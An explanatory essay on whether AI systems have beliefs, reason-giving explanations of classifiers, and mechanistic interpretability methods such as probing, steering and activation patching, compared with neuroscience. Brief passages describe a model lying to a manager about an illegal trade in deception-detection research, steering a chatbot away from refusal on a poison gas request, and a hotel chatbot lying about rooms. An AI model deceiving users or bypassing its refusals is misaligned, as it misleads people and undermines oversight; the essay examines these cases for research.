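We might say that the beliefs belong to the characters and not the chatbot, just as Sherlock Holmes's beliefs belong to Holmes and not the page. Or we might credit the chatbot with beliefs and desires of its own, such as a desire to say what the character would say and a lot of knowledge about Victorian railways. These would let us predict both conversations. We think about an actress in the same way when we use Lady Macbeth's ambition to predict her lines and her own ambition to predict that she will come to rehearsal.

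But an actress goes home after the play, and we can see what she is like there. It is less clear where we could see the chatbot out of character. Its usual manner as a polite assistant also comes from training and instructions, so the assistant may be another part it plays.

Whether psychological explanations can be true of a machine matters a good deal to researchers who want to detect deception. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), an agent with no beliefs can't really mislead anyone, but language models' beliefs change easily with the context, and models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. Suppose researchers tell a model that it works at a bank and has just made an illegal trade. A manager asks about the trade and the model denies it. The model may be lying to the manager, or it may be writing the next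 line of a story about a banker who lies, and its words would be the same in either case.

One approach is to look for what stays the same when the chatbot changes character. The landlady and the engineer may both say that the Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened in 1830. If the chatbot can also book tickets, it may choose the train over the coach for a user in a hurry, whichever character it is playing. A dispositionalist would then have some reason to say that it believes the train is faster. But if everything it says and does about the safety of trains changes with the prompt, it has no belief about their safety. Fodor would ask whether some state inside the network stands for the safety of trains and stays the same even while the landlady is complaining about them.

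So there may be no single answer to whether a chatbot has beliefs, since it might have them about dates but not about danger. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) also notes that a language model may give inconsistent answers to different users and prompts, and treats whether AI systems have beliefs and other stable states of this kind as a largely empirical question.

### The party in Smallville

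Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make the most thorough case for machine beliefs. Their case concerns language agents, which are programs that add a memory and a planning routine to a language model. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023.

Each resident of Smallville starts with a short description of their job, relationships and goals. As a resident moves around, the program records their observations in English. The language model rates each memory's importance, picks out those relevant to the present situation, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day. The plan goes into the memory too, and the model can revise it if something comes up. One resident began with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. She met all the other residents, invited them, asked what they would like to do there and worked their answers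 into her plans.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply several theories to this resident. For Dennett, she has the goal because without it little would connect a long list of conversations. For a dispositionalist, she has it because she is disposed to do what would tend to bring about a successful party, given what she has observed. Fodor's conditions seem to fit best, because the sentences in her memory can be true or false, they affect what she does, and we can predict her actions from their content. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini allow that theories may give a different answer if they require consciousness or define belief by its exact role in human minds. The main strength of their argument is that readers can accept its conclusion without choosing between Dennett and Fodor.

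The resident is also less puzzling than the landlady. Her goals stay in a file from one day to the next, and the agent is the whole system, including the file, so there is no need to look for a separate agent playing her role.

However, the sentences in the file have their meaning because people speak English, just as the words on a shopping list do. A shopping list isn't a set of desires, even though it can be satisfied or unsatisfied and causes people to buy eggs. The file in Smallville differs from a shopping list because a language model reads its sentences and acts on them sensibly. This again raises the question of whether the model treats "You want to hold a party" as a goal or as the opening of a story about someone who holds a party. The answer doesn't matter for Dennett, as long as the party takes place, but it might for Fodor, so his conditions are harder to meet than a file of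 English sentences makes them look.

*Can AI systems have free will?* makes a cautious case for attributing beliefs to machines. It argues that we would fail to capture what many AI systems can do if we looked only at their low-level algorithms, and that the usefulness of treating them as agents is at least good evidence that they are agents.

The case against attributing minds to machines starts from how easily people see minds where there are none. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) compares our reaction to fluent text with seeing faces in clouds, and calls it "linguistic pareidolia". People credited even ELIZA, a simple early chatbot, with understanding and empathy. Some philosophers answer that this impression soon wore off with ELIZA but doesn't with language models. Freire and colleagues reply that language models can become less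 accurate in long conversations, and that even a perfectly consistent model might just produce a stronger illusion.

All this counts against trusting our impressions, but Freire and colleagues don't claim that every attribution is mistaken. Their argument also doesn't count against careful tests of what a belief predicts, such as repeating the poison gas request in Portuguese. If the predictions keep coming true, Dennett would say that the chatbot has the belief and that there is nothing further for us to be wrong about. People who still think the chatbot might have no beliefs must be relying on a more demanding account of belief, such as Fodor's or Schwitzgebel's, and they need to say which.

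Judging from Smallville, some machines seem to have beliefs and goals in Dennett's sense. It is much less certain whether a language model has them in Fodor's sense.

### Snow, wolves and reasons

Most of the AI systems that make decisions about people, such as loan applicants or prisoners, learned from labelled examples to sort them into categories. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can explain what these systems do by giving the systems' reasons.

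Zerilli argues that for many purposes we can explain AI systems' decisions in the way we explain people's. When a council bans tall buildings, we don't ask for scans of the councillors' brains; we accept that they wanted to protect the local parks and believed the ban would do so. A full account of the brain's workings would be too complicated to be useful to us, and the same is true of a deep network. If a machine takes over a job from a person, Zerilli sees no reason to demand a deeper explanation of its decisions than we would of the person's, unless something special about the case requires it.

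He also defends this kind of explanation because it is short enough to understand and lets us predict what the system will do in other cases. He thinks these two features are often all that someone who knows the field needs to judge whether a decision was justified.

One of Zerilli's examples is a network that uses 80 facts about a prisoner to predict whether he will reoffend. Zerilli treats those facts as beliefs that someone feeds into the network, and the generalisations it learned in training as beliefs already built into it. Suppose it has learned to rate prisoners as high-risk if their offence scores above 8 out of 10 for seriousness and they are over 21. Then we can predict that a well-behaved 18-year-old first offender whose offence scores 7 will get a low rating. The desire Zerilli attributes to the network is just to assign a risk score, which he concedes is rather trivial.

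He thinks the word "belief" is more than a metaphor here, though he doesn't say that the network literally has beliefs. Something plays the same part in our predictions of the network as a belief does in our predictions of a person.

Zerilli's clearest example is a network that learned to tell wolves from huskies. The wolves in its training photographs generally had snow behind them and the huskies didn't. Researchers used a method called LIME, which makes many small changes to an input, records how the output changes and fits a simple model to the results. This showed that the network was relying on the snow. Zerilli states this as a reason: the network believed that snow indicates a wolf, and there was snow in the picture. Snow is not part of being a wolf, so we can see at once that the reason is bad.

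Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, instead want reasons so that a human decision-maker can stay responsible. In their example, a manager called Herbert thinks that April should be on a shortlist of three, and a hiring system leaves her off. Without the system's reasons, he can't tell whether it left her off because of something he missed or because it is biased against black women. Even if he learns that it would have recommended April had her mother not bribed Yale to admit her, he doesn't know whether the system counted the bribe against her or merely stopped counting her Yale degree in her favour. He might agree with one of these and not the other. He could find out which it did from a list of the system's reasons that gave the weight and role of each.

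Baum and colleagues loosen the idea of a motivating reason. A person's motivating reason must seem to her to count in favour of the action, but they don't require a system to be aware of anything. If a piece of information plays the right part in producing the system's recommendation, they call it one of the system's reasons. They accept that people may have to reconstruct these reasons from a simpler model that behaves like the original in similar cases.

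Joris Graff rejects both proposals in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*. Some philosophers think a reason explanation describes the causes of an action or the agent's dispositions. Graff says that even on this view the agent must have the normative attitudes that go with a motivating reason, and it is unclear how the states of a black-box model could provide them. Other philosophers think a reason explanation interprets the action and shows what was good about it from the agent's point of view. Whoever gives the explanation should then be able to answer further questions about why the agent thought this was the thing to do. Graff argues that this makes no sense for black-box models, which lack recognisable beliefs and concerns.

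April could ask Herbert why work experience matters so much for this job, and he might say that the last manager had none and the staff were miserable. If she then asked why he didn't count her two years abroad, he would have to defend himself or change his mind. If we ask why snow should count in favour of "wolf", the only answer is that there was snow in the training photographs. That explains what caused the network to rely on snow, but it isn't a reason the network had for relying on it.

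Zerilli and Graff could agree about everything that happened in the wolf case, including that the classification depended on the snow and that a person who knows this can reject the classification. They disagree about whether this is enough to make the snow a *reason*. Zerilli thinks it is if talk of beliefs and desires helps us predict the output. Graff also wants something to count in favour of the output from the system's own point of view.

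I think the trivial desire matters most here. Zerilli says that it adds something, because knowing what a parole officer believes about reoffending doesn't tell us what he will do unless we also know that he is trying to judge the risk fairly, rather than, say, taking bribes. But the officer can act on his beliefs in many ways, whereas the network can only produce a score. We can predict that the classifier will label a picture with snow in it "wolf" exactly as well without attributing a belief and a desire to it. The intentional stance adds nothing to the prediction, which is what counted against applying it to the thermostat, so Graff seems to be right that the classifier has no reasons.

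Zerilli's argument doesn't require the system to have beliefs or desires. He grants that an explanation without them would do just as well if it were equally short and predicted equally well. Graff's criticism doesn't refute his main claim, that we can often judge an automated decision without a full account of the network. Peters likewise thinks that explainable AI can supply public reasons that justify an opaque system's output, but the system need not have acted on those reasons. *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025) uses "reason" in a weaker sense, in which a neuron can be evidence for a proposition without anyone having acted for a reason. It describes a way to calculate how strongly each neuron supports a proposition, such as that an image shows the digit 2.

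Graff warns, however, that calling the snow a reason may give people false expectations and lead them to rely on the system too much. Peters identifies one such expectation in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*. People who give reasons for what they did often try to live up to them afterwards. If Herbert tells April that he turned her down for lack of experience, he will find it awkward to hire someone with less. A LIME explanation puts no such pressure on the network. This weakens Zerilli's comparison between people and machines, because a person who states a reason reports on her last decision and can also help to make her later ones predictable.

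Chatbots complicate Graff's side of the argument. Unlike the wolf classifier, a chatbot that advised Herbert could answer April's questions for as long as she asked them, perhaps better than he could. But Graff requires the answers to be accurate, and the chatbot could argue very well that work experience matters even if April's work experience had no effect on its advice.

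## Mechanistic explanation in brains and in neural networks

Suppose the chatbot tells Herbert that it marked April down for lack of work experience. He can check whether her experience mattered by changing the number of years on her application and asking again, but that won't tell him how the years affected the advice. To find that out, someone has to find the parts of the calculation that register the years and trace their effects on the answer. Biologists explain hearts and cells in much the same way.

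In *Explanation*, Bechtel and Abrahamsen define a mechanism much as Millière and Buckner do, by its parts, what the parts do and how they are organised. The heart pumps blood because its chambers contract and relax and its valves stop the blood from flowing backwards. Timing matters too, because a heart with the right parts would still pump badly if all four chambers contracted at once.

Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver give another well-known definition, which Franklin-Hall (2016) quotes in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*. They say a mechanism regularly produces changes from a starting condition to a finishing one. Bechtel and Abrahamsen worry that this makes living things sound too linear, because their parts keep responding to the rest of the body. This definition fits a language model fairly well, since each run starts with a text and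 finishes with a probability for every token.

To explain a phenomenon mechanistically, a scientist first identifies it. She then breaks the system down into operations and physical parts (decomposition) and works out which part performs which operation (localisation). Finally, she tests her account by interfering with a part or by recording what happens inside the system while it works. Not every way of dividing a system helps. Craver points out that one could dice anything into cubes, but the cubes wouldn't do anything that explained the phenomenon.

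Localisation can also show that a part is real. In 1949 the cell biologists Albert Claude and George Palade argued that the Golgi apparatus, which people had seen in stained cells since the nineteenth century, was an artefact, because they had made similar-looking structures out of materials much like the stains. Palade later showed that newly made proteins travel to the Golgi area and collect there in packets for export. Serious investigators stopped doubting that the structure existed once they knew what it did.

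### A mouse that has to wait

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares research on brains with research on neural networks. One of its examples is a mouse experiment by Li and colleagues (2016). In a delayed-response task, a mouse gets a signal for a movement but has to wait before making it. It still makes the right movement after the delay, so something in its brain must hold the plan in the meantime.

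Neurons in the anterior lateral motor cortex are active during the delay, and their activity predicts the movement. That makes the area a good candidate for holding the plan. But each hemisphere has one such area, and the recordings fit at least three mechanisms. One hemisphere might hold the plan by itself, each might hold its own copy, or the two might depend on each other.

Li and colleagues briefly silenced one side. Its activity deviated from the earlier pattern but quickly returned to it once the silencing stopped. When they silenced both sides, the pattern had not returned by the end of the delay. This suggests that both sides hold the plan, and that a side that loses it can recover it from the other. Recording more undisturbed mice would have been a poor way to discover this, because the three mechanisms differ mainly in what happens after a disturbance.

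### Finding Paris in a language model

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, took similar steps with 17 language models. Among other things, they wanted to explain why a model favours words about one subject, such as Paris, over words about another, such as Tokyo.

As a language model processes a text, it keeps a long list of numbers for each token, and every layer reads this list and adds to its values. Wu and colleagues looked for a direction in that list that represents Paris. A direction is a fixed pattern of changes that raises some of the numbers and lowers others. To find it, they averaged the list over sentences about Paris and subtracted a neutral baseline.

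Suppose the list has only two numbers, which average 5 and 1 in sentences about Paris and 2 and 5 in neutral ones. The difference is (3, −4). If we draw this as an arrow, its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, and dividing by 5 gives a direction of length 1, (0.6, −0.8). Wu and colleagues then pushed the model in that direction while it processed a neutral prompt, using the formula

*h*′ = *h* + *c*‖*h*‖*d*

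where *h* is the list, ‖*h*‖ is its length as an arrow, *d* is the direction and *c* is the strength of the push. If *h* is (3, 4), its length is also 5. A push with *c* = 0.5 adds (1.5, −2), so the list becomes (4.5, 2) and the later layers continue from there.

A direction passed the test if it made words for its own concept more probable relative to words for a rival concept, if the rival's direction did the opposite, and if random directions did neither. In five models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters (weights and biases), 71 to 100 per cent of the concepts passed. In one case, a push along the Paris direction turned a neutral story towards the Eiffel Tower, and the text stayed fluent. When Wu and colleagues instead increased the activation of the single unit most selective for a concept, the text got worse and didn't turn to the concept. Examining the units one at a time would probably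 have missed these directions.

This explanation is less complete than the one for the mouse. It includes a part and its effect, but not how the earlier layers produce the Paris direction or what the later layers do with it.

### Recording, stimulating and damaging

Most methods for studying networks have a counterpart in neuroscience. A neuroscientist records from a brain with electrodes or a scanner, while an interpretability researcher uses a program to save a network's activations. She can then train a probe, a simple model that predicts some fact from the activations, to find out what information they carry. Wu and colleagues trained probes to predict a city's latitude and longitude from the activations at its name, then tested them on cities left out of training. The probes worked in every model they tried. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes probing as essentially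 the same as multi-voxel pattern analysis, in which neuroscientists use the pattern of activity in a brain scan to predict, for example, what someone is looking at.

A probe can find information that the system never uses. Hu and colleagues cite research on human vision in which scientists could read the category of an object from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicted how people would categorise it. Similarly, a probe that finds the latitude of Lyon doesn't show that the model uses it when someone asks how to drive there from Paris.

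Pushing a model along a direction is called steering, and its counterpart in neuroscience is stimulation. Neuroscientists have found that passing small electric currents into parts of the brain that respond to faces affects how people and monkeys perceive faces. According to *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026), researchers have found directions for refusal, sentiment and truth as well as for places. An engineer might therefore push the chatbot away from refusal to make it comply with the request for poison gas. That would show that the direction affects refusals, but the chatbot might also comply because the push had impaired its understanding of the request. Wu and colleagues found that steering had the most effect at low to moderate strengths, and that stronger pushes made the text worse.

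Ablation is the counterpart of a lesion. A researcher sets a component's output to zero, or sometimes to its average value. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) recommends ablation as a first step because it tests whether a component is necessary for some behaviour. The result can depend on the input. In the small network with units A and B, whose output is A − 2B, setting B to zero changes the output only when both inputs are 1, raising it from 0 to 2. Someone who tested only the other three input combinations would conclude that the network doesn't need B.

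Damage is also hard to interpret because the rest of the system reacts to it. When researchers suddenly silence a certain region in a zebra finch's brain, the bird's song is severely disrupted at once, but when they destroy the region permanently, the song gets worse for a while and then recovers. Hu and colleagues argue that sudden silencing also disrupts the circuits that the region feeds into, which makes the region look more important for singing than it is.

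In a language model, ablation can make a component look *less* important than it is. When researchers ablate attention heads, which carry information between tokens, later components partly compensate for the loss, to a degree that varies by input. This happens within a single run, with the weights unchanged, so the model has no time to relearn anything as the finch did.

### Transplanting an activation

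Activation patching replaces information instead of removing it. *CBMAS* (2026) traces it to work by Vig and colleagues (2020) and Meng and colleagues (2022). A researcher runs the model on two prompts that lead to different outputs. She then runs it on one of them again, but overwrites a component's activation with the value it had on the other. A common way to score the result is

effect = (patched − base) / (source − base)

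where "source" is the output on the prompt that supplies the activation, "base" is the output on the prompt that receives it, and "patched" is the output after the transplant. An effect of 0 means that the transplant did nothing, and an effect of 1 means that it produced the whole difference between the two outputs.

We can measure the output of the chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a poison gas by the score of "Sorry" minus the score of "Sure". For the poison gas request, this was 2 − 1 = 1. Suppose it is −3 for a lemonade recipe. If we copy one layer's activation from the poison gas run into the lemonade run and the output rises to 0, the effect is (0 + 3) / (1 + 3) = 0.75. This activation then accounts for three quarters of the difference between refusing and complying, at least for these two requests.

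The score is harder to interpret when components work against each other. In the small network, source inputs of 1 and 0 give A = 1, B = 0 and an output of 1, while base inputs of 1 and 1 give A = 2, B = 1 and an output of 0. If we transplant only B into the base, the output is 2 − 0 = 2, so the effect is 2. If we transplant only A, the output is 1 − 2 = −1, so the effect is −1. Transplanting both gives an effect of 1. The network needs both components, because A counts the inputs that are on and B cancels the count when there are two. The individual scores therefore don't mean that B is doubly useful or that A is harmful.

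Hu and colleagues distinguish between showing that a component makes a difference and showing what it does. They also note that patching results can change depending on which second prompt is chosen and how the output is measured.

Patching has no close counterpart in neuroscience. To do the same in a brain, a neuroscientist would have to record the activity in one region while a woman looked at the rain, then reproduce exactly that activity in the same region of her brain on a dry day, leaving everything else as it was.

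### Better parts and the links between them

Single units make poor parts because many of them respond to several unrelated things. In 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic looked for better parts in a very small language model, using a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. Its training rewards it for rebuilding the original activations from the list and penalises it for using many entries at once. Each entry, called a feature, tends to stand for something more specific than a unit does.

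*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) describes how Bricken and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to extract more than 4,000 features from a layer of 512 units, including features for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew. A rater who didn't know which were features and which were units found the features much easier to interpret. Neuroscientists also re-describe their recordings, but they usually reduce thousands of signals to a few, whereas a sparse autoencoder produces more features than there are units and relies on only a few being active at a time.

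The method used to find features might be creating what it seems to reveal, which was also the worry about the Golgi apparatus in 1949. Hu and colleagues report that a network's activity can be broken down into features in more than one way. Separately trained sparse autoencoders can produce different individual features, although the broader groups of directions they cover are more stable. A feature is more credible if the model also uses it. When Bricken and colleagues turned features on, the model's text changed predictably, which is some evidence of use, but another set of features might have passed the same test.

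An attribution graph is a diagram of how features influence one another during a single run, with a number on each arrow for how much one feature contributed to the next. In a graph of the small network with both inputs at 1, the arrow from A to the output would be labelled 2 and the arrow from B would be labelled −2. For the poison gas request, a graph might have arrows from features for gas and for killing to a feature for refusal. The nearest counterparts in neuroscience are wiring diagrams of the brain and maps of which regions influence which. But if the features in a graph are artefacts, the arrows between them are too, and a graph of one run might not hold for the next prompt.

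### Cells and chips

Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, give three reasons for expecting more success with networks than with brains. Researchers know a network's design, its training data and all its weights. They can run any experiment they can think of, as precisely as they like, and see all its effects. They can also build networks that are easier to study. Li and colleagues couldn't rerun a trial exactly, as researchers can with a network, because the mouse would remember the first trial.

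Networks are still very large. The 175 billion that Baron mentions is the number of parameters in GPT-3, an early relative of ChatGPT. People often mistake it for the number of neurons, but each unit has many weights, so parameters are better compared to the connections between neurons in a brain.

The bigger difference is that a neuron is a cell, while a unit in a neural network is a step in a calculation. A unit is not tied to a particular piece of silicon, since the circuits that calculate one unit may calculate another a moment later, and a different chip could calculate both. The strict counterpart of a neuroscientific explanation would therefore describe voltages and transistors. When researchers explain a model's refusal in terms of features and directions, they are describing the calculation, which the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished from the hardware that carries it out.

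Rabiza considers the objection that networks are therefore not genuine mechanisms, since some philosophers think a full mechanistic explanation must include all the relevant physical details. He replies that a description of the calculation still limits what the hardware can be like, because the hardware must be able to perform that calculation. He calls such a description a "mechanism sketch", Gualtiero Piccinini and Craver's term for an account that leaves out some structural details.

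A sketch of the mechanism seems to be enough for most questions about chatbots. The make of chip, like token prediction, is the same whether a chatbot refuses or complies, so neither can explain the difference. Wu and colleagues repeated their steering test on a model with 32 billion parameters after storing its weights less precisely. The average effect was 4.3 instead of 4.9, a difference small enough to be chance.

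Sometimes the hardware does matter. Chips round numbers off, and the rounding can depend on the order in which they are added. If two candidates for the next token are almost tied, a chatbot may answer the same request differently on two occasions, even with the random choice of tokens switched off. To explain that difference, someone who knew every feature and weight would still need to know what the chip did.

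### Donkey Kong on a chip

The methods of neuroscience are hard to check on brains, because nobody knows the right answers. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried them on a chip people already understood, the MOS 6502, which was the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Other researchers had photographed the chip, worked out how its 3,510 main transistors were connected and built a simulation that could run old video games. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as three kinds of behaviour, and recorded every transistor while each game started up.

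Engineering students learn that a processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for instance by adding the numbers in two small stores called registers. Jonas and Kording asked whether the methods of neuroscience would lead to an explanation like that.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" reports what happened to three video games when each transistor in a simulated chip was jammed in the "on" position, one at a time. In 1,560 cases none of the games would start. In 200 cases two of them failed, and in 186 only one did. Jamming any of the other transistors made no difference. The transistors perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, and some games happen to need a particular one while they start up. A neuroscientist who found a transistor that only Donkey Kong needed might wrongly conclude that it was specialized for that game.

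Jonas and Kording's recordings of the chip were misleading in similar ways. Some transistors switched at rates that closely followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, as some neurons follow features of an image, but none of the five they examined was directly related to brightness. When they averaged activity over regions of the chip, they found rhythms much like those in brain recordings, but the chip's rhythms were by-products of its computation. A statistical method for finding how regions influence each other correctly showed that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip keeps its results. When the chip ran the game Pitfall, however, the method missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

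When they reduced all the recordings to six underlying signals, some did match the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. But a person could know that the chip has a clock without knowing how it adds.

Jonas and Kording's study is a good reason not to rely too much on experimental access to a network. Kästner and Crook's second reason for optimism is that researchers can run any experiment on a network and see all its effects. This was also true of the simulated chip, but Jonas and Kording, with all the data they could want, still didn't arrive at the explanation of how a chip works that students learn from a textbook.

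Jonas and Kording say they tested a naive use of these methods, so their study doesn't show that experiments can't explain the chip or a network. The only behavior they could study was a whole game starting up. They think damaging transistors would have taught them more if they could have made the chip do the same sum repeatedly. They also say they could have searched for adders if they had known processors have them. Researchers who study language models can choose two prompts that differ by a single word and transplant activations from one to the other, a method Jonas and Kording didn't try. These researchers are closer to Li and colleagues, who had three mechanisms in mind and chose experiments that would tell them apart.

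In another way, networks are harder to explain than the chip. Engineers designed the chip out of modules with separate jobs, so there was a short explanation to find. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that developers design only a network's training process, not the capabilities that result. A trained network may have no neat modules. Jonas and Kording also knew that they had failed, because they could compare their results with what engineers already knew about the chip. Nobody has a blueprint of the mechanisms in a language model, so a tidy but wrong explanation of why it refused a request could go unnoticed for a long time.

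### Rebuilding a curve detector

Researchers who have no blueprint can test an explanation by building something from it. Kästner and Crook, as well as Rabiza, base much of their case on a 2021 example of this, in which Nick Cammarata, Chris Olah and colleagues studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies images.

The researchers had noticed units that seemed to respond to curves. To see what each unit in the early layers responded to, they generated images that activated it as strongly as possible, then sorted the units into families. They followed the connections back from the curve units towards the input and found a simple sequence. Edge detectors feed detectors for short lines, which combine into detectors for longer lines and rough curves, and these combine into curve detectors. The curve units might instead have been detecting particular curved objects, so the researchers tested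 them on artificial curves with different colours and fillings, and the units still responded.

Then they took a blank network and set its weights by hand, following their own account. The curve detectors in this network responded to images much like the trained ones. This is better evidence than a single ablation or push, because it tests the parts and their organisation together. They could describe what the original circuit does in a few sentences, though it has about 50,000 parameters.

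Kästner and Crook argue that explainable AI needs more research like this. A method such as LIME can show that a network relied on snow in one photograph, but even many such results won't show how the network works as a whole. Kästner and Crook think people need to know this to predict what a system will do in untested situations. They give the example of CLIP, a network that matches images with text. When someone stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. LIME could have shown that CLIP relied on the label. But researchers also found units inside CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which explains the mistake and suggests that many other labels would also fool CLIP. This would matter to someone using a similar network to look for weapons at an airport.

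They also answer several objections. One is that nobody could examine 175 billion parameters. They reply that nobody needs to, because the same patterns recur many times and a fairly abstract description is often enough. They add that if people lack concepts for what goes on inside a network, they can invent some, as scientists have always done. The work is slow and expensive, but discoveries about one network may carry over to others. Hu and colleagues cite some support for this. In several studies, a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly constant across training stages and model sizes, although the components that carried it out changed. A researcher who knew the algorithm would know what to look for in a new model, but would still have to find the components that carry it out.

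Rabiza, who also favours the mechanistic approach, is more cautious about how far it will go. The curve circuit contains about 1 per cent of the parameters in InceptionV1, which has five or six million. The language model that Bricken and colleagues analysed had a single layer, whereas GPT-3 has 96. In a large network, each component's function may depend so heavily on all the others that no useful decomposition exists. Even a correct explanation may be about features too abstract for people to understand.

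Researchers have since applied some of these methods to much larger models, but mostly to find parts rather than whole mechanisms. *Understanding Large Language Models* concludes that current explanations generally cover only a narrow range of capabilities, prompts or units.

Wu and colleagues also show how easily an effect of the method can be mistaken for a property of the network. When they pushed each model by the same fixed amount, as many researchers do, larger models seemed easier to steer. But that amount ranged from 12 to 27 per cent of the length of the model's own activations, so it disturbed some models more than others. Once they had adjusted for this and chosen the best layer and strength for each model, they found no clear trend, though they couldn't rule out a moderate one. When they looked for units that respond to numbers, they found with one selection method only units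 whose activity steadily rises or falls as the number gets larger. With another method, they also found units that respond most to one particular size of number, as some neurons in animals do.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. Knowledge of the curve circuit comes close to allowing such prediction, though only for curves. Knowledge of the Paris direction serves a practical goal, because an engineer can use it to make a model talk about Paris, but she still has to run the model to find out what it will say.

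## How the two kinds of explanation fit together

When an engineer pushes a language model along the Paris direction, she changes some numbers in a long list and also changes what the story is about. Philosophers would say that these two descriptions belong to different levels of explanation. A level is a way of describing a system that has its own terms and its own regularities. For example, stories about Paris tend to mention the Eiffel Tower, a regularity that would be impractical to state as a list of weights. But the numbers determine the subject of the story, so the two levels must be connected somehow, as must the woman's belief about the rain and the neurons in her brain.

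### Three questions about a cash register

David Marr said in *Vision* (1982) that to understand anything that processes information, we have to answer three questions about it. A 2024 paper by He, Achterberg and colleagues explains these questions with a cash register, an example Marr also used.

At the computational level, we ask what the system computes and why. A cash register adds prices, and Marr's explanation for why it uses addition was that addition has the properties we want in a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, and the order in which the cashier rings up the items doesn't change the total. At the algorithmic level, we ask how the register represents numbers and what steps it follows. It might use decimal digits, add the last digits first and carry the one, but it could also use binary or Roman numerals. At the level of implementation, we ask what physically carries out these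 steps, which might be cogs or a chip.

Dennett matched these levels to his three stances, which would put belief-desire explanations at the top, but they fit poorly there. "She believes it will rain and wants to stay dry" does give the point of taking an umbrella, which sounds like Marr's "why". But a computational description of the cash register only relates prices to totals, without mentioning the steps in between. The woman's belief is such a step, since she acquired it at breakfast, it may be false, and it helps cause her to pick up the umbrella. In these respects it is more like a carried digit, which belongs to the algorithm.

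A psychological explanation gives a purpose, as Marr's top level does, and cites inner causes, as his middle level does, but it leaves out most of what an algorithm would specify. We can explain why someone took an umbrella without knowing whether she pictured the rain or said the word to herself, or how many steps her reasoning took.

### Parts and wholes

Marr's levels are easy to confuse with levels of mechanism, where things at a lower level are parts of things at a higher one. When the woman picks up her umbrella, her hand closes, muscles in her forearm contract, and proteins slide past one another inside each muscle fibre. The proteins are parts of the fibre, the fibre is part of the muscle, and the muscle is part of her.

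Marr's three questions can all be asked about the same system, whether that is a whole cash register or the one circuit in it that carries digits. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) therefore distinguish Marr's levels from levels of size. A researcher may study units, circuits or directions, and her choice doesn't determine which of Marr's questions she is answering.

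Neurons are parts of a person, but it is much less clear that beliefs are. People who conflate psychological and neuroscientific explanation tend to picture them as the bottom and top of a single hierarchy. If Dennett is right, a person has beliefs in roughly the way that some people have a bad temper, which isn't located anywhere in the body. If Fodor is right, a belief is a state inside the person, and it makes sense to ask where it is.

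### Recalling a capital city

Vilas and colleagues apply Marr's levels of analysis to a language model that completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris". They use four levels because Marr and Tomaso Poggio originally had an extra one, between the algorithm and the hardware, for the basic operations from which a system builds its algorithms.

At the computational level, the model receives a fact's subject and relation (France, capital) and has to supply its attribute (Paris). This level also covers why the model does this, which is that users want true answers from a chatbot. One possible algorithm raises the scores of words associated with the subject and words associated with the relation, then picks the word with the highest total. Suppose "France" adds 3 to "Paris" and 3 to "wine", while "capital" adds 2 to "Paris" and 2 to "Rome". "Paris" wins with 5. (The full version also adds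 a boost that depends on the subject and relation together.) The basic operation could be a kind of memory in which one pattern of numbers detects "France" and a second, paired with it, adds whatever is associated with France. At the lowest level, certain layers of the network carry out this operation.

Vilas and colleagues complain that many researchers go straight to the bottom level and stop once they find a component that affects the answer. In one line of work, researchers located the layers that seemed to carry a fact and expected editing those layers to be the best way to change it. Later research found that where a fact seemed to be stored was a poor guide to where an edit would work. Similarly, in neuroscience, people had long known which parts of the brain were involved in speech, but they understood what each part did much better once somebody proposed a sequence of steps for it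 to carry out.

The top-level description of what a network can do may also be wrong. A network that seems to have a general idea of an animal may be relying on the background, as the wolf classifier relied on snow. A researcher therefore has to find out which capacity she is explaining before she looks for its mechanism.

He et al. take a case closer to psychology, in which a chatbot tells a customer that a hotel has two rooms left when it has twenty. At the computational level, they would ask what deception is, what the chatbot gains by it and when it lies. At the algorithmic level, they would ask how the chatbot represents the true number of rooms and an intention to deceive, and how the two representations combine. They would turn to the circuits only after that. The purpose of the lie therefore belongs to the computational level, and the belief and intention belong to the algorithmic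 level. An ordinary psychological explanation, that the chatbot knew there were twenty rooms and wanted to hurry the customer, covers parts of both.

According to a 2024 paper, research on deception had concentrated on circuits and somewhat neglected the computational level. The paper also cites the discouraging precedent of *C. elegans*, a tiny worm. Biologists have mapped every neuron and connection in the worm, but the map alone was not enough to explain its behavior.

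### Pegs and banknotes

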